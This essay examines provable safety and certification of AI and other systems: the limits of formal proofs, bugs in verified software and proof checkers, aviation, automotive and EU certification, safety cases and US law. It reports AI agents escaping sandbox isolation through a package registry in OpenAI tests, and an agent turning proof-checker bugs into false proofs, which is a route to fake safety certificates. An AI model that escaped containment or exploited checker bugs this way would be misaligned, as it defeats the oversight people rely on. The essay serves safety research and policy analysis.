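Of the work that proofs require, AI seems most likely to eliminate the work of renewing them after an update. Amazon's engineers have found that small, seemingly unrelated edits can make verified code fail its checks, and on one product these failures became bad enough to delay releases. Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at repairing such proofs. If an update doesn't change the specification, AI could repair the proof and a checker could confirm it without human involvement.

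When an update changes what a program is supposed to do, people still have to revise the specification and review it again. Proofs about compiled code, like those for Signal and the 123 libraries, can also need redoing when only the compiler changes, because a newer compiler can produce different machine code. A law that required a valid certificate for every version would have to allow for urgent security fixes, or users would have to run software with a known flaw while they waited for the proof.

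## What a correct proof leaves unproved

A correct proof applies to a mathematical description of a system. Whether the system itself is safe also depends on how well the description matches it. Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI, and most of the dispute over that claim is about how closely such descriptions can match real systems.

### The argument that proof is the only safe path

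Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every situation that fits a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. Computers have only a finite number of states. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find and a malicious one would exploit. They accept that a system could be safe without anyone writing out the proof, but people would then be relying on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate.

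The inference is easy to confirm for a small system. Suppose a laboratory has an inner and an outer door that must never be open together, and a controller opens either door only if the other is closed. If both doors start closed, the system can reach only three states: both closed, only the inner door open, and only the outer door open. A search that covers all three is a complete proof that the doors are never open together. If the programmer had forgotten the check on the inner door, the same search would have found that opening the outer door and then the inner one leaves both open.

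Suppose a sensor can jam and report an open door as closed. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to doors with working sensors. If the engineers add jammed sensors to the model, the search finds a violation and they have to change the design, perhaps by linking the doors mechanically. If nobody thinks of jammed sensors, the proof succeeds even though the laboratory is unsafe. If the proof fails, the model contains a violation, but a successful proof does not rule out violations that the model leaves out.

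Omohundro gives the real example of Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. An attacker who repeatedly accesses certain memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells and use this to extract cryptographic keys. A proof that assumes memory works perfectly would not cover this attack.

A violation can also exist but be very hard to find. Anyone can in principle read an encrypted message by trying every key, so "no outsider can ever read this" is strictly false. But with a 128-bit key, trying them all at a trillion keys a second would take about $10^{19}$ years. Cryptographers depend on this difficulty, and Omohundro acknowledges that many of their security proofs assume, without proof, that certain calculations are very hard to reverse.

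A system with finitely many states usually still has too many to search. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ of them. Kang and Kim treat finiteness as irrelevant in practice because a defender can never check every state.

Tegmark and Omohundro say that supporters of other approaches should explain in detail how those approaches guarantee success. That is a fair demand of anyone who claims certainty from tests. But a proof cannot guarantee that its model is right, so Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also relies on evidence for the model.

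### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's long 2024 critique of the agenda starts with the lack of precedents. A proof that a drone could never hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson argues that some such proofs would already exist if they were remotely practical.

The closest examples are much narrower. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, and showed that bugs in the software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the descent itself, or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis that puts software at about a fifth of the total risk of failure for Mars missions. Roughly half of those missions have failed, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only to about 40%.

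Dickson's central objection is that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or society. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the body together, possibly for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read a reply or where they will repost it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

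Even with perfect rules, a proof would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and people would still have to correct its errors.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI point out that a certificate can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Dickson replies that limiting the chance of a synthesis machine making a dangerous pathogen to 1% is of little interest when attackers can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of one in a billion per attempt would be well worth having, since it would reduce that chance to one in ten million. But Dickson expects any meaningful limit to need almost as detailed a model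 as an outright proof.

Dickson expected AI to get better at writing proofs, but doubted whether it would supply the missing models and data before it became dangerous itself. So far, much as Dickson predicted, writing proofs has become easier far more quickly than modeling the physical world has.

### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro's main answer is that engineers can design systems so that safety is provable, leaving out parts they cannot analyse, instead of having to analyse whatever system they are given. For example, if a program has to run a search that might never end, they can add a time limit and a safe fallback, and then prove that the program always responds in time.

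For DNA synthesis, Omohundro wants a much simpler guarantee than the one Dickson attacks. A synthesis machine would make only sequences with a cryptographic signature from a government database or a review committee. Engineers would prove that the machine checks signatures and that nobody can bypass the check, which would not require a model of the human body.

This proposal is sensible but less ambitious than the 2023 virus scenario, in which the design system released only designs that were provably safe for humans. With signatures, people use ordinary biological evidence to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof ensures only that the machine follows their decisions.

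Omohundro also argues that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces behind everyday events. Another participant in the debate objected that nobody could use this theory alone to predict how water freezes under pressure, without experiments to show which approximations work. Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't require a full simulation. For a weight of mass $m$ on a frictionless spring of stiffness $k$, the total energy

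$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

never changes, where $v$ is the weight's speed and $x$ its distance from rest. The speed term cannot be negative, so $x$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. If someone pulls the weight out by 10 cm and lets go, it will never travel further than that, however long it swings.

The car's invariant works the same way. But critics doubted that a large neural network has an invariant this simple, and Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail. The plan is to prove limits on what these systems can do. That depends on finding limits that matter and that engineers can enforce.

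In the debate over bridges, Omohundro noted that engineers build reliable ones from tables and design rules, without simulating every atom, and that a computer could check a proof that a design follows the rules. A critic answered that the rules work because their users want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a bad design that satisfied every rule. Omohundro conceded that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries and called for much stricter rules, but nobody in the debate could say what those rules would be.

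Accidents raise the question of how detailed a model should be. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. One commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof would be hopeless from basic physics but trivial from a circuit diagram, which leaves out the possibility that a power source fails. Omohundro replied that engineers cannot prevent every physical failure, but they can calculate limits on how often failures happen and design systems that reduce the damage.

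### Software that must not harm unknown systems

Another commenter in the debate, a self-described great proponent of proof-carrying code, raised a problem unrelated to physics. A proof can show that a program never overflows its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But a few ordinary requests from the program to a database server on the internet might trigger a bug that nobody has discovered, and it is unclear how anyone would write a specification that rules this out.

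A specification could forbid the program from affecting anything outside itself, but then the program would be useless. If the program is allowed to send requests, the proof has to cover every system that might receive them, including each system's faults, and the person checking the proof does not have the code for all those systems. This problem arises even in software, where every part is exactly defined. The commenter thought that proving a DNA sequence harmless to human biology would be a similar but much harder problem.

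Omohundro proposes protecting the systems that receive requests. If a database server provably handles every possible request safely, the sender does not need a proof that its requests are harmless. This is a good approach for a power station or a bank, whose owners can verify their own software. It does not justify certifying the sender as safe while most of the systems it might reach are unverified. Omohundro expects the transition to verified systems to be difficult and possibly deadly.

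### What undecidability rules out

Some people reject provable safety because of a result from 1936, when Alan Turing proved, in effect, that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Kang and Kim show that, likewise, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe.

Suppose a procedure could always determine correctly whether a program would ever delete the user's files. A programmer could then write a program that runs this procedure on its own code, deletes the files if the answer is "it never deletes files", and stops without deleting anything if the answer is "it does". Either way the answer is wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

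Particular programs can be very hard to classify too. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and delete every file if it finds one. On a computer with unlimited memory, this program is safe exactly when the hypothesis is true, so nobody could have proved it safe before November 2026.

But none of this prevents anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. The theorem is about a single procedure that would work for all programs, and a regulator who accepts only programs that come with a proof does not need such a procedure. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system around its safety proof before deployment, as does Omohundro.

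Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, is much more pessimistic, arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is completely verifiable, and concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Such a system would need a proof covering every future version of itself, or a gate that worked against all of them. Yampolskiy is right that nobody has shown this to be possible. However, the paper defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence, which is too vague for anyone to prove the problem solvable or unsolvable. Yampolskiy also demands complete safety, on the grounds that partial safety means nothing when human existence is at stake, but no certificate could meet that standard because every certificate has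 assumptions.

### Four conditions behind a certificate

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof implies a safe deployment.

| Condition | What can happen if it is false | How people can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | The "proof" may contain an invalid step | Run independent checkers, and keep them small enough to read |
| The logic is consistent | The logic can prove false statements | Rely on long experience, since a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency |
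| The specification expresses what people mean by safety | The system does harm without breaking the specification | Have people read it, and add deliberate bugs to see whether the proof fails |
| The model matches the deployed system | The model is safe but the system is not | Inspect, measure and attack the real system |

Consistency is the least worrying of these. Suppose a logic proved that a program never does harm, but some input made the program do harm after a thousand steps. The logic could also prove that the program does harm, by reproducing those thousand steps as a proof, so it would contain a contradiction. A sound checker could therefore accept a proof of a false safety claim of this kind only if the logic were inconsistent. Mathematicians have studied the logics in common use for about a century without finding a contradiction.

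Each system needs its own evidence that the model matches it. Kang and Kim think different proofs can share the other three conditions. That seems optimistic for specifications, because a payment agent and a car need different ones.

The formal model used in a safety proof includes assumptions about how the AI is isolated. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, isolation failed because the package registry gave the agents a way out that bypassed the sandbox's controls. OpenAI had treated the registry as a channel for downloading software, but the agents found that they could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof based on OpenAI's description would have been valid, yet the agents would still have escaped. In September 2026, Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated AI models to the real internet.

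### Bugs around verified code

Researchers have repeatedly looked for bugs in verified software, which gives some idea of how often the assumptions fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the "shim", the layer that connects verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer.
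- Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in the specifications.

Most of the shim bugs came from ordinary mistakes about how computers behave. One server was written as if a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and it crashed when a request arrived in two. The same server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another case, code from a verified program ran out of memory because the proof did not cover memory use.

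One of the specification bugs shows that a proof can cover less than its readers think. Applications generally expect a server to carry out each request only once, even if the network delivers it twice. The researchers disabled one system's protection against duplicates by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not think their specification promised this property. They added a comment to the code to make that clear.

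Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols themselves, the complicated rules that keep the computers in agreement. Even mature unverified systems have many such bugs. The researchers studied only three research prototypes and focused on their source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems elsewhere. Still, the 16 bugs they found were clustered in components of only a few hundred lines, and they built tests that detect 13 of them.

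Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, provide a larger test. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

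One of these was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. Its silent mistranslations came from six bugs in an early stage that the proof did not cover. Two further bugs came from an incomplete model of a processor. The processor had 16 bits for a certain number, which allowed values down to -32,768, but the model omitted this limit and CompCert produced -44,432. Another program caught the error before it did any harm.

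Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages after six years of processor time, though they found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers they tested. This is strong evidence that proofs work for the code and properties they cover. The team did find bugs in CompCert's early stages, and its main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of that code.

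Most recent failures fit the same pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code. In one, versions of the code for different kinds of processor ordered the bytes of a number differently, so some users of Signal's encryption could not decrypt messages. The mistaken assumption was that code outside the proofs needed less scrutiny than the code they covered.

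The company and its critic disagree about the rest. Cryspen replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", according to *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's own firm, Symbolic Software. By April the firm had raised its count to 16 vulnerabilities. Its paper *The Verification Facade* (2026) lists among them wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms, assumptions that let people prove false statements. If so, "verified" means little for the affected code, even if the proof checker accepted every step. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan wrote for Cryspen that it is important to be precise about what a proof guarantees, and that the company had begun revising its documentation.

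A verified program also depends on the software that runs it. In April 2026 a researcher had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof that, for files under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file restores the original. Over a weekend and 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, according to kirancodes.me. It did find one in the runtime, the support software every Lean program uses, and the error affected every version of Lean released until then. The agent also found a way to disable the program, which a summary on jmason.ie (2026) attributes to a missing specification.

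Developers have some choice about what to trust. Amazon uses a verified program to add random noise to private data. Lean FRO notes that a custom tool turns the verified version into the one that runs, which avoids relying on Lean's compiler but requires the custom tool to be correct.

### False proofs that a checker accepted

All of these certificates also depend on the proof checker, which can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's checker and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof, according to Openwall (2026). Three days later a researcher traced the disproof to a bug in Lean's checker.

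In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another bug, which made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Kang and Kim report that version 4.34.0 fixed three soundness bugs that AI testing had exposed. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of proving a contradiction. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove anything, including that a dangerous program is safe.

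As a matter of mathematics, even the most powerful AGI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem", as Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, but an AI could get a false certificate by finding a bug in the proof checker. A second checker helps only if it rejects the false proofs that the first one accepts, and in the Collatz case the second checker did not reject the false proof.

The developers fixed these bugs soon after people reported them, and a regulator could recheck old certificates with the corrected version. That would expose a false proof, but it could not undo whatever the certified system had already done. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, it would be safer to require that several checkers with no shared code accept the proof, and to let outsiders attack those checkers before anyone relied on them. An insurer would still have to price the chance that one of the assumptions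 fails.

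## How formal evidence counts in certifying aircraft, cars and machinery

Laws already bar airlines from carrying passengers in uncertified aircraft, and bar anyone from selling a power saw in the European Union until its manufacturer has shown that it meets safety rules. None of these laws requires a mathematical proof. Aviation regulators accept proofs in place of some tests, while car and machinery regulators rely mainly on tests, documents and inspections. All of these regulators are still working out what to require when a machine includes a learned component.

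### How aviation regulators approve software

If a failure could destroy an airliner, regulators want it to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test software for that long, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Regulators therefore look at how the developer wrote and checked the software. They use DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European authorities both accept as a way to comply with the law.

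The standard sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would do more harm. The table leaves out level E, for software that cannot affect safety.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Serious injuries, or a crew close to losing control | Every outcome of every decision |
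| C | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Every statement |
| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | No requirement |

Developers start with written requirements and must be able to trace each one to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also base their tests on the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. Code that the tests never reach may do something nobody asked for.

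At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected it. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. For a decision with ten conditions joined by "and", 11 tests are enough, whereas a proof would cover all 1,024 combinations.

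### Proofs in place of tests

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use formal proofs as evidence. The method has to be sound, meaning it never declares a property true when it might be false, and the developer has to justify every assumption. If a proof replaces the tests, the developer can no longer use test coverage to find code that no requirement calls for, and has to look for it another way. Airbus used proofs instead of tests to check small units of code in part of the A380's software.

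Developers must still test the compiled program on the aircraft's own processor, because a proof about source code does not show that the program works there. Collins Aerospace (2019), which makes aircraft electronics, said in a slide presentation that formal methods eliminate "some, but not all" testing. It said the real reason to use them is to cut costs, because computers can take over tedious reviews and find defects before they become expensive to fix. Aviation companies can therefore have a good commercial reason to write proofs even though no law requires it.

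### Neural networks in aircraft

DO-178C does not work well for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, from the point of view of three aerospace companies. A network's behaviour comes from its training data, so developers cannot trace a requirement such as "warn the pilot about aircraft straight ahead" to particular weights. Measuring coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

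The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers of neural networks to provide "learning assurance", which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers have to show that their data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and that the network still works after they move it from the training computers to the aircraft. They also have to estimate how well it will perform on new inputs.

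Tests can support such an estimate only up to a point. If a network passes three million independent, representative tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million times. The same confidence in a rate of one in a billion would require three billion tests. This helps to explain why EASA, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, will at first accept learned components only at the less critical levels, C and D, and only if training finishes before the network goes into service.

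EASA has not finished its rules for AI. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a third version of its technical guidance in June 2026, according to its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The new guidance adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and extends to operations where no human may be present. Until the rules are final, EASA can set special conditions for each application.

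The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with a real product, a small neural network built by Collins that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces a program that needed much more computation. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough, including descriptions of the training data and test results, and did not relax its standards even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

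Companies and regulators from both sides of the Atlantic are also writing a shared standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the group could not agree on guidance for A and B.

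The FAA worries that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants measurements of the deployed network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. A verifier can prove limits on the size of that change, at least for small networks, so the FAA's approach would probably give proofs a larger role.

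EASA and Collins tested how useful proofs could be in a joint study called ForMuLA, published in April 2023. They used a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, so that maintenance crews know when to replace it. EASA reports that formal methods, together with statistics, helped check the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. For example, a developer might want to prove that the estimated life never goes up when the signs of wear get worse. If the network broke this rule, crews might leave a failing bearing in place longer.

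The study matched these methods to specific objectives in EASA's guidance, so a developer could use a proof as part of an application. But people use this network's output on the ground, where they have time to question it. EASA also found that the tools still needed work before they could handle networks with many inputs. ForMuLA is good evidence that proofs can help certify small networks, but much weaker evidence about networks that interpret camera images, which are among those aviation companies most want to use.

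### Authorising self-driving cars in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The government must publish safety principles that aim for authorised cars to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have a company that takes responsibility for how it drives. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

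An unauthorised car can still be legal to use, but someone has to drive it and is responsible for what it does. It is an offence to let it travel with neither a driver nor a licensed operator, or to market it in a way that could make people think it can drive itself. Regulators have to keep monitoring authorised cars, and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act does not mention proofs, and it leaves most details about evidence to regulations.

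A computer cannot check whether a car meets the standard of "careful and competent" driving. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a more precise standard called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted self-driving cars to cause fewer than one death per billion hours of driving. They estimated that showing this with road tests alone would take about 30 billion miles, and a software change could mean starting again.

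RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. For a car travelling at speed $v$ behind another travelling at speed $w$, the safe distance is

$$vT + \frac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2b} - \frac{w^2}{2B}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $T$ is the response time of the car behind, $A$ is the most it might accelerate during that time, and $b$ is the least it will then brake. $B$ is the hardest that the car in front might brake. The first three terms are the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car in front covers before it stops.

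With the numbers from the earlier car example, the first three terms again come to 54.35 m. If the obstacle is another car, also travelling at 20 m/s, and it brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s², it covers 25 m before stopping. The safe distance then falls to 29.35 m, which is less than the 40 m that a driver following the two-second rule would leave.

The proof again uses an invariant. A car may drive freely while its distance is safe. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the car must start braking at $b$ or harder within $T$ seconds. The distance was safe until that moment, so the car has enough room to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as $B$.

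RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close in both directions, and the direction that became unsafe last determines how each car must respond. For example, if a car swerves into the next lane just ahead of another, the car that swerved is responsible. RSS defines the cause of a crash as a failure to make the required response, so a car that always makes it never causes a crash. If everyone on the road complied, there would be no crashes within the model.

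A compliant car can still be in a crash, because its safety depends on the values engineers choose. Suppose the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, when the gap is 29.35 m. In the worst case the formula allows, the car behind would hit it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Under RSS, the car behind would not be at fault, since it made the required response. A 2022 IEEE standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a model like this needs, but leaves others to set the values.

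Pedestrians make these choices harder. A car that allowed for someone running out from behind every parked van could hardly move, so RSS assumes limits on what pedestrians will reasonably do. A car could hit someone who exceeds those limits and still be blameless under RSS. The car also has to detect people and vehicles, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest combining sensing systems that rarely fail together. If two independent systems each missed something once in about 32,000 hours, they would miss it together roughly once in a billion hours. But heavy rain could affect both at once, so engineers would have to test how independent they are.

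The British standard therefore differs from the RSS guarantee. A careful and competent driver often prevents a crash that would have been someone else's fault. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, but its proof that a compliant car is blameless does not depend on that rule. A manufacturer could use RSS to show that its car follows sensible rules, but it would still need driving records to show that the car crashes no more often than careful drivers do, whoever is to blame.

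### Conformity assessment in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires a "high-risk" AI system to undergo a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the rules, before anyone sells or uses it. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, such as choosing job applicants, or because it is a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift. General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

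These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market before its date can generally stay there without an assessment until its design changes significantly, though suppliers to public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

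Under the EU AI Act, developers assess their own systems for every listed high-risk use except biometrics, such as face recognition, according to the European Commission's online guide *Article 43*. Even for biometrics, they don't need an outside assessor, called a notified body, if they fully apply official standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which may involve a notified body.

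The assessor, whether inside or outside the company, checks documents on topics like risk management, data and human oversight. The Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness, and tests against measures and thresholds that the developer has set in advance. A developer could include a proof, but does not have to.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. However, if a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the developer planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial. A proof that a runtime gate blocks unsafe actions, whatever the model learns, would give the developer a much stronger argument that later learning will not make the system dangerous.

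Machinery has stricter rules for some learned components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces an older directive and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by Pilz (2023), a maker of industrial safety equipment. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that always need a third-party assessment. Two of them cover safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

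An example would be a camera system that learns to recognise hands and stops a saw when a hand comes too close, if it kept learning in the factory. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before it is sold. Aviation regulators are stricter, since they will not yet approve any system that learns in service.

The rule could also encourage manufacturers to build simpler safeguards, because it applies only to learning systems that perform a safety function. If a manufacturer uses machine learning to plan a robot's movements but stops the robot with an ordinary light barrier, the planner would probably not need a third-party assessment under this rule. The manufacturer would have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to give the safety function to a part that engineers can verify.

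The July 2026 changes moved most AI requirements for machines out of the AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the machinery rules are now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission still has to write the detailed AI requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Assessors may have to judge learned safety components without those requirements for the first year and a half that the machinery rules apply.

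### Safety cases

Engineers may have a proof about one part of a machine, tests of another and years of operating records. They often combine this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries have since adopted them.

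A safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the car that must not hit a stationary obstacle, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller always leaves enough room to stop | Proof |
| The finished software does what the proof assumes | Tests on the car's own computer |
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | Brake tests with worn tyres and a full load |
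| The sensors do not overstate the gap | Road trials |
| These conditions remain true as the car ages | Inspections and records from cars in use |

Suppose the tests show that the brakes fall short on at most one journey in a million, and the sensors on at most three. If the other claims hold, the car will hit a stationary obstacle on at most four journeys in a million. A better proof could not reduce this figure, so the manufacturer should spend its money on better sensors.

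The FAA has sponsored a related approach for aircraft. Paul, Prince and colleagues apply it to an AI system that helps line up an aircraft with the runway. The developer has to argue that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves that way, and that anything else it does is harmless. The last point is especially hard to argue for a neural network, because nobody can point to the parts that do something extra.

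A safety case is only as good as the search for errors in its claims. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed serious dangers, a failure engineers call "paper safety".

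AI companies have begun to use safety cases too, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, criticize much of this work because AI developers tend to write the case after they have built a model, and argue that the model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers instead start the case during design, use it to record the decisions that make the aircraft safe, and update it until the aircraft is retired.

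They also found gaps in the arguments. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test results, with no reasoning to connect the two. But a model's failure at hacking tests supports that claim only if the tests were hard enough, the model performed as well as it could, and attackers could not improve its performance with better tools. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence.

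Other critics doubt that AI companies should write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's worry seems reasonable in light of the Nimrod example, particularly when the company writing the safety case wants to release the product.

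Starting earlier would help AI developers, but it would not solve their main problem. They know much less about which training choices keep a model from deceiving people than aerospace engineers know about which design choices keep an engine from failing, so a record of training choices would be weaker evidence of safety. Developers can offer stronger evidence about the ordinary software around the model. A proof that a payment agent cannot exceed its budget could support one claim in a safety case, as the proof about the controller does for the car. Claims about the model itself would still depend on tests.

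## Making uncertified AI illegal, by statute and in hardware

No American law makes it illegal to run an AI model without a safety certificate, and the leading federal bill would not either. Current laws require developers to publish information about risks and, in Illinois from 2028, to hire outside auditors. A chip could in principle enforce a much stricter rule by blocking anything uncertified. The AI chips on sale in 2026 can check who wrote their control software, and some can help show their location, but none appears to check whether a model is safe.

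### What a ban has to define

A law could forbid anyone from running an AI model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations unless a licensed body has checked a proof that the model can connect only to approved computers. Even for a law this simple, legislators would have to decide which systems it covers, which property the proof must establish, who may certify, who bears the burden of proof, which changes void a certificate, and what the penalty is.

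The number of training operations is a convenient way to decide which systems the law covers, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods each year halved the computation needed for a given ability, a model that first took $10^{26}$ operations could be matched two years later by one that took a quarter as many, which the law would no longer cover. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more developers.

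The property in this example is narrow enough to prove about the software around a model, but a model that satisfied it could still give users dangerous advice. If the law also covered that harm, nobody could supply the required proof.

A proof checker could do much of the certifier's work, but somebody would still have to decide whether the specification is strict enough and whether the real data centre matches the one described in the proof.

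The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe keeps an unproved model switched off, even if it is safe, while requiring the government to prove that it is dangerous lets it keep running until officials do so.

The law should void a model's certificate when the model gains a new tool or connection, but voiding it after every update would cause needless delay. Further training would change the model's weights, but a proof about its network connections might not depend on those weights.

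If a company expects to gain $100 million from an uncertified model and has a one in four chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $400 million for the company to lose money on average.

### What American law requires

The table compares three state laws with the federal bill.

| Law | Status | Disclosure | Outside audits | Approval before release | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
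| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yes | Yearly from 2028 | No | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Yes | Yearly, plus assessments of the largest developers at least every six months | No | No |

All three state laws require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that a developer can comply with California's law by covering the required topics without revealing much. xAI's framework, for example, describes its practices only briefly and in general terms.

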